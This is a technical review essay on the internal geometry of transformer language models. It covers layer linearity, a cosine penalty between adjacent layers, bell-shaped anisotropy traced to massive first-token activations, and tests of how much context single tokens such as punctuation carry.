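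If normalization causes the waste, changing it might be better than pruning afterward. Sun and colleagues divide the normalized copy in layer l by the square root of l, which slows the growth of the stream, and they report lower loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that this scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers without making the later ones more useful, while adding layers gradually during training does increase the use of depth. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tests models of up to 512 layers, the scaling made results worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary normalization before each block stopped helping after 256, and only the paper's own method kept improving almost throughout.

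### Linearity during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity fell during pretraining and rose during fine-tuning, but they measured the fall in s and the rise in u. The two trends are therefore not directly comparable, and u could in principle rise in both phases. For example, if updates grew from 10% to 30% of the stream's length during pretraining while u rose from 0 to 0.5, s would still fall from 0.990 to 0.959. Measuring u at the pretraining checkpoints would show whether the trend reverses.

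The group fine-tuned models on three tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and turned each task into a choice between two labels. A fourth task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to score answers according to human preferences. The increases in u varied widely. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, u rose by 0.22 to 0.38 in three OPT models but by 0.02 to 0.05 in Llama 2 7B and three sizes of GPT-2.

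Choosing between two labels requires little information, which may contribute to the rise in linearity. If fine-tuning stretches the updates along one direction that carries the answer, a matrix that predicts this direction can score well even if it misses everything else. Scoring each direction separately would show whether this happened.

### The cosine penalty

The group also tried to influence linearity from the start of training. It trained models of 150 and 650 million parameters, built on the Mistral design, on TinyStories and a set of synthetic textbooks. To the usual loss for predicting the next token, it added

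L = λ Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁))

where xᵢ is a token's embedding after layer i and λ, set to 0.5 in the reported runs, controls the strength of the penalty. The term is 0 when adjacent embeddings point the same way. An update at right angles to the stream and 10% as long adds 0.005 to the sum (before multiplying by λ), and one that is 50% as long adds 0.106. The penalty therefore pulls neighbouring layers together in direction, but leaves them free to differ in length.

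| Model | SuperGLUE mean | Story rating |
|---|---|---|
| 650M | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M with penalty | 46.06 | 6.08 |
| 150M | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M with penalty | 42.78 | 5.44 |

GPT-4 rated the stories by grading the models' completions of TinyStories prompts for grammar, creativity, consistency and plot. All four grades rose at both model sizes. The group also tried penalizing the squared distance between adjacent embeddings in the 150M model. This raised the story rating less, to 5.14 or 5.17 depending on the penalty's strength, and the stronger penalty lowered the SuperGLUE mean to 40.64.

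The SuperGLUE gains are less convincing than the averages suggest. With the penalty, two of the ten scores fell for the larger model and four for the smaller one. Some of the tests are also small. CB, where accuracy fell for both models, has 56 evaluation questions, so the larger model's drop from 42.86% to 41.07% is a difference of one question.

The larger model's BoolQ score rose from 48.5% to 57.5%, which accounts for a third of its total gain. But the answer to about 62% of BoolQ's questions is yes, so always answering yes would beat every model in the comparison. The 150M model rose from 38.8% to 44.2%, starting from almost the score it would get by always answering no. Both models could have improved by answering yes more often, without understanding the text any better. BoolQ and MultiRC, another reading test with two possible answers, account for 94% of the 150M model's total gain.

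Better evidence comes from a test in which the model picks the right ending for a short story. Guessing would score 50%, and the penalty raised accuracy from 61.8% to 64.4% in the larger model and from 59.9% to 61.4% in the smaller one. A linear classifier trained on the 650M model's embeddings also did better on this task with the penalty. Still, the paper gives one result per model and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and the models were trained on small, unusually simple datasets. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty needs testing on a wider range of tasks.

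The group also reports that the penalty lowered linearity at every layer. The paper's conclusion specifies that this means linearity without the residual, u, which does not depend on how large the updates are. The result is therefore compatible with a rise in s, which should occur because making adjacent embeddings more alike makes the updates smaller. It remains unclear why the smaller updates should also be less linear. The group suggests that a model may compensate for the reduced variety between layers by strengthening its non-linear processing, but leaves testing this hypothesis to further work.

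The same result could arise without any strengthening. Each block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Ignoring normalization, if a layer would have added xB to the embedding x, the next layer can get the same effect by replacing its matrix W with (I + B)W. The linear part of an update is therefore partly redundant, and training under the penalty might remove it first. Suppose half the variance of an update is linear, so u is 0.5. If the penalty removes nine-tenths of that half, u falls to 0.09 (0.05 divided by 0.55), even though the non-linear part hasn't changed.

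Reporting s alongside u would help decide between these explanations. If the unpredictable share, 1 − s, grew under the penalty, that would support the compensation hypothesis. If it shrank or stayed constant while u fell, the penalty would have mainly removed linear updates. The test would be clearest on the feed-forward blocks alone, where attention cannot confound the result.

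## What the shape of embeddings and the memory of single tokens show

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev and colleagues examined how embeddings are distributed within each layer. They ran the enwik8 text through three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) and a range of decoders, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon, Llama 2 and OPT. For each layer they computed the anisotropy, the share of variance along the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

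In the encoders, anisotropy stayed roughly the same across layers. In all the decoders, it rose toward the middle layers and fell toward the end, forming a bell-shaped curve. According to AIRI, the peak is close to 1. (Mussabayev and Mussabayev later found no bell shape for the text tokens in their image-and-text models.) The group also found that, across training checkpoints of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew at first and then levelled off.

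Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, rose sharply at the start of training and then declined. The group measured this in four Bloom models, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B, averaging over all layers. AIRI reports that the dimension never exceeded 60, although these models' embeddings have between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates. The rise and fall did not track the warm-up, the initial period in which developers gradually raise the learning rate.

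Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first expands information into more dimensions and then compresses it into "more compact concepts". They report that performance kept improving while dimensionality declined. They caution that the two phases may depend on the training data and settings, that the findings may not apply to all transformers, and that it is still unclear how anisotropy affects practical tasks.

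The decline in intrinsic dimension alone doesn't show that concepts became more compact. The estimate uses only the distances from each embedding to its two nearest neighbours, and a drop in a few layers could lower the average over all layers. A more direct test is whether simple classifiers find concepts more easily at later checkpoints. More training doesn't always lower the intrinsic dimension either. TinyLlama-1.1B trained on about nine times as much text as Bloom-1.1B and ended with a higher intrinsic dimension, though its embeddings also have more components.

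A few extreme embeddings hardly affect this estimate, because each contributes one ratio among thousands, but they can dominate anisotropy.

### How one token can produce the bell

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the high anisotropy of the middle layers to massive activations. These are extremely large values in the embedding of a particular token, typically the marker many models place at the start of a text.

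Their proof is short. The largest squared singular value is the greatest sum of squared positions that any direction can give. Take the direction of the massive token's embedding. That token contributes its full squared length, M. If the other tokens have a total squared length R, they contribute aR, where a is the share of R that lies along the same direction. The largest squared singular value is therefore at least M + aR. Dividing by the total, M + R, and writing c for M/R gives

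p₁ ≥ (c + a) / (c + 1)

where p₁ is the anisotropy without centering. If c is 9 and a is 0, p₁ is at least 0.9, however evenly the other tokens spread. In a text of 1,024 tokens, this requires one embedding about 96 times as long as the others. In six decoders, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the length of the first embedding jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

The jump usually occurs within the first few layers. Toward the end of the network, the other embeddings lengthen until the first is less than ten times as long. In a text of 1,024 tokens, c is then below 0.1 and the bound no longer guarantees a dominant direction. The early jump and the later lengthening explain the rise and fall of the bell-shaped curve. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equals the measured anisotropy. The massive activation and the dominant direction also emerge together in training, around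 step 1,000 of 143,000, which fits the early growth that Razzhigaev and colleagues observed.

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the output of the first layer's feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B for the first token only. That token's embedding then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. They measured compression by an entropy that is 0 when all the squared length lies along one direction. It dropped to 0.02 in the intact model but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 after the removal. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 85–100% to zero.

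The process differs slightly in other models. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up massive activations in several stages, and removing only one stage reduces the compression without eliminating it. Gemma 7B starts with large embedding norms at every token position, then shrinks all but the first.

### Does the explanation hold after centering?

The theorem applies to uncentered embeddings from one text, whereas the 2023 study centered its embeddings and pooled many texts. Centering makes little difference if the massive tokens are rare and point the same way. Suppose that they make up a share f of the sample and are L times as long as the other embeddings, which spread around the origin at right angles to them. The anisotropy after centering is then at least

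fL² / (fL² + 1)

If one token in 100 is massive and 30 times as long as the others, this is 0.9. The assumption of a common direction is realistic, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All (2026)* reports that in Qwen3-4B the massive token's embedding keeps a stable direction across inputs and across the layers after it emerges.

Razzhigaev and colleagues do not state whether they dropped first tokens or how long their texts were. The best available check comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, who study a tool for breaking embeddings into interpretable directions. They measured the same centered share of variance in the middle layer of several decoders, with and without the first token of each text:

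| Model | All tokens | Without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the first token accounts for nearly all of the effect. In the other three models, either the whole cloud of embeddings is elongated or massive tokens also occur elsewhere in the text. For Gemma, removing the remaining special tokens lowers the share to 14.9%. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen3-8B, a relative of Qwen 2.5 7B, dropping the longest 0.8% of embeddings in an early layer cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

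For Pythia, the evidence comes from the length of the texts. If each text contains a fixed number of massive tokens, making texts four times as long divides f by four, and fL² should fall by the same factor. One can recover fL² from a measured share p as p/(1 − p). Delisle and Tan measured Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths:

| Tokens per text | Share along strongest direction | Implied fL² |
|---|---|---|
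| 128 | 87.6% | 7.1 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 2.0 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.49 |

The implied values fall by factors of 3.5 and 4.1, close to the prediction. An elongated cloud of ordinary tokens would not produce this pattern. The pattern also means that the height of the bell in a published plot depends partly on how the researchers divided their text.

The bell is real and learned. In Pythia-160M, the centered share rises from 5% in the table of token vectors to above 90% in the middle layers. It then drops to 45% in the second-to-last layer, partly rebounds in the last, and falls to 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies it never exceeds about 5%. But in the models where Delisle and Tan could remove the massive tokens, the bell mostly reflects those tokens rather than the shape of the whole cloud.

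The drop at the final normalization also bears on a dispute about whether all transformers are anisotropic. Godey and colleagues argue that anisotropy may be inherent to them. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, identify the large Pythia models as a counterexample and find that these models optimize their final normalization to spread embeddings evenly around the origin. This is consistent with the bell-shaped anisotropy curve that the Moscow group found in Pythia-2.8B, because embeddings can have a dominant direction in the middle layers and still be evenly spread at the output.

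### Whether the middle layers compress information

The dominant direction could serve a purpose even if it has a mechanical cause. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and late layers refine it for prediction. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers work best on embeddings from 25% to 75% of the way through the network. But this does not show that the massive token causes the classifiers' success. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary tokens' embeddings have no dominant direction once the first token is removed, so their information has not collapsed onto a single line.

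Eliasof (2026) reaches a similar view from multiple-choice questions in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*. In 14 decoders, the centered embeddings of a prompt occupied the fewest effective dimensions in the middle layers, then spread out again in patterns that matched the answer options. The calculation covers every token in the prompt, so a first token with a massive embedding could create this bottleneck by itself. The interventions are stronger evidence that these layers matter, because changing the embeddings of one candidate answer near the bottleneck could change which answer the model later preferred.

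Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, looked instead for a cause of anisotropy in training. In the token tables of Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, the entries for frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints (a correlation of about −0.5). They also found that gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, were concentrated along the main directions of the model's early activations, often by a factor of ten or more. Both effects were weaker in EuroBERT, an encoder. The gradient concentration follows partly from arithmetic, because a weight matrix's gradient is the error signal multiplied by the matrix's input, so directions with large inputs tend to get large gradients. Bernas and colleagues therefore also tested removing these directions, which usually made the gradients more even than removing the same number of other directions.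 The effects were strongest early in training, when anisotropy grows, but they do not explain why it peaks in the middle layers.

### Reconstructing a text from one token

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues moved from the cloud to single tokens and asked how much of the preceding text one can recover from each. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a text through the model and collect one token's embeddings from all layers.
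2. Combine them into a single vector, using learned weights and a small two-layer network.
3. Give this vector to a trainable copy of the model, which tries to reproduce the text before the token.

The contextualization score is the loss of this reconstruction, −log P(preceding text | vector), so a lower score means that more of the preceding text can be recovered from the vector. The group trained the system on simple stories, textbooks and code, then scored tokens in fragments of Wikipedia articles.

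In OPT, Phi and Llama models, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the best scores, while nouns were among the worst. The group suggests that models may use seemingly minor tokens to aggregate memory or overall meaning.

A simpler possibility is that the embeddings of tokens such as commas and "the" contain context because the model uses it to predict the next word, rather than because it has set those tokens aside as a store. A comma has little meaning of its own, so context may be easier to extract from its embedding than from that of "photosynthesis". After "the", a model also needs context to work out which noun should follow.

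A mathematical result shows why recoverable context differs from stored context. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost surely give the last token different final embeddings. For any two texts, the squared distance between these embeddings is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different embeddings. Random initialization almost surely avoids the weights where the distance is zero, and gradient descent does not lead to them.

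In a decoder, every token is the last token of the text up to that point. A noun's final embedding therefore identifies the preceding text just as uniquely as a comma's. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the OPT models, and its result may not hold when numbers are rounded. But Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons in six models and found no two texts with the same embedding.

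Their algorithm recovers the exact text only when it has the embeddings at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from a single embedding to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language (2026)* treats a model as invertible only if one can find the inverse in practice. The contextualization score is likewise a practical measure of how easily one particular decoder, with limited training, can extract the text, so a better decoder could change the ranking of nouns and commas.

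### The link to linearity

Razzhigaev and colleagues also report a strong positive correlation between a token's recoverable context and the linearity of the transformations it goes through. Across 13 models, the correlation ranges from 0.050 in Llama 3 8B to 0.561 in Gemma 2 9B. One score therefore accounts for between 0.3% and 31% of the variance in the other. All the correlations are statistically significant, but with enough tokens even a negligible correlation would be significant.

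The way the scores are calculated makes the correlation hard to interpret. A token's non-linearity error depends partly on the length of its embedding. The contextualization formula, as printed, adds up the loss over all the preceding text, so later tokens score worse because they have more to reconstruct. Word type could also affect both scores. Comparing occurrences of the same word at the same position, with errors measured relative to embedding length, would remove these influences.

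### What the deletion tests measure

To see whether the tokens matter, the group deleted them from two benchmarks: MMLU, whose questions have four options, and BABILong, which hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and". In one version, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning. These are the accuracies of Llama 3 8B:

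| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
| Stopwords | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 0.351 | 0.307 |
| GPT-4o's selection | 0.403 | 0.360 |

On MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25, deleting stopwords removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while deleting punctuation removes only 6%. Deleting articles leaves the BABILong result unchanged, even though articles are determiners, the kind of word with the best contextualization scores. The damage from deleting tokens therefore does not follow the ranking that the memory explanation would predict.

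Deletion also does more than remove a possible store of context. Typical stopword lists include "not", "before" and "where", whose loss can change a question or make it unanswerable. The remaining text is also unlike what the model trained on. Having GPT-4o select the tokens to delete was meant to address the loss of meaning, but on BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.308 with this selection and 0.322 with all stopwords and punctuation removed. If these tokens stored context, removing only some of them should have done less harm. GPT-4o may have made mistakes in the long passages, or the difference may be noise, since the group gives no margins of error. Deleting the same number of other kinds of tokens would be a useful control.

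### Changing embeddings instead of text

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, avoided the problems of deletion by leaving the text intact and changing the embeddings. They used small GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models, fine-tuned to answer logic puzzles with true, false or unknown. In one test, they set the embeddings of all periods and question marks to zero at a given layer, and took a collapse in accuracy to mean that punctuation was necessary there. In the reverse test, they kept only these embeddings, set all others to zero, and concluded that punctuation was sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

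Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one layer of DeepSeek and in none of Gemma's. Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was sufficient on its own in the last five layers. This is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role, because the question mark ends the prompt, where a decoder normally has to gather the information for its answer.

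Chauhan and colleagues ran a better test, using periods. They took the embedding of the first period in one prompt, such as the one after "Ben is purple", and substituted it for that of the first period in another prompt, which did not mention Ben. They then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the sentence the period came from about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. So in these two models, a period at that layer can carry usable information about the sentence before it. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect at any layer.
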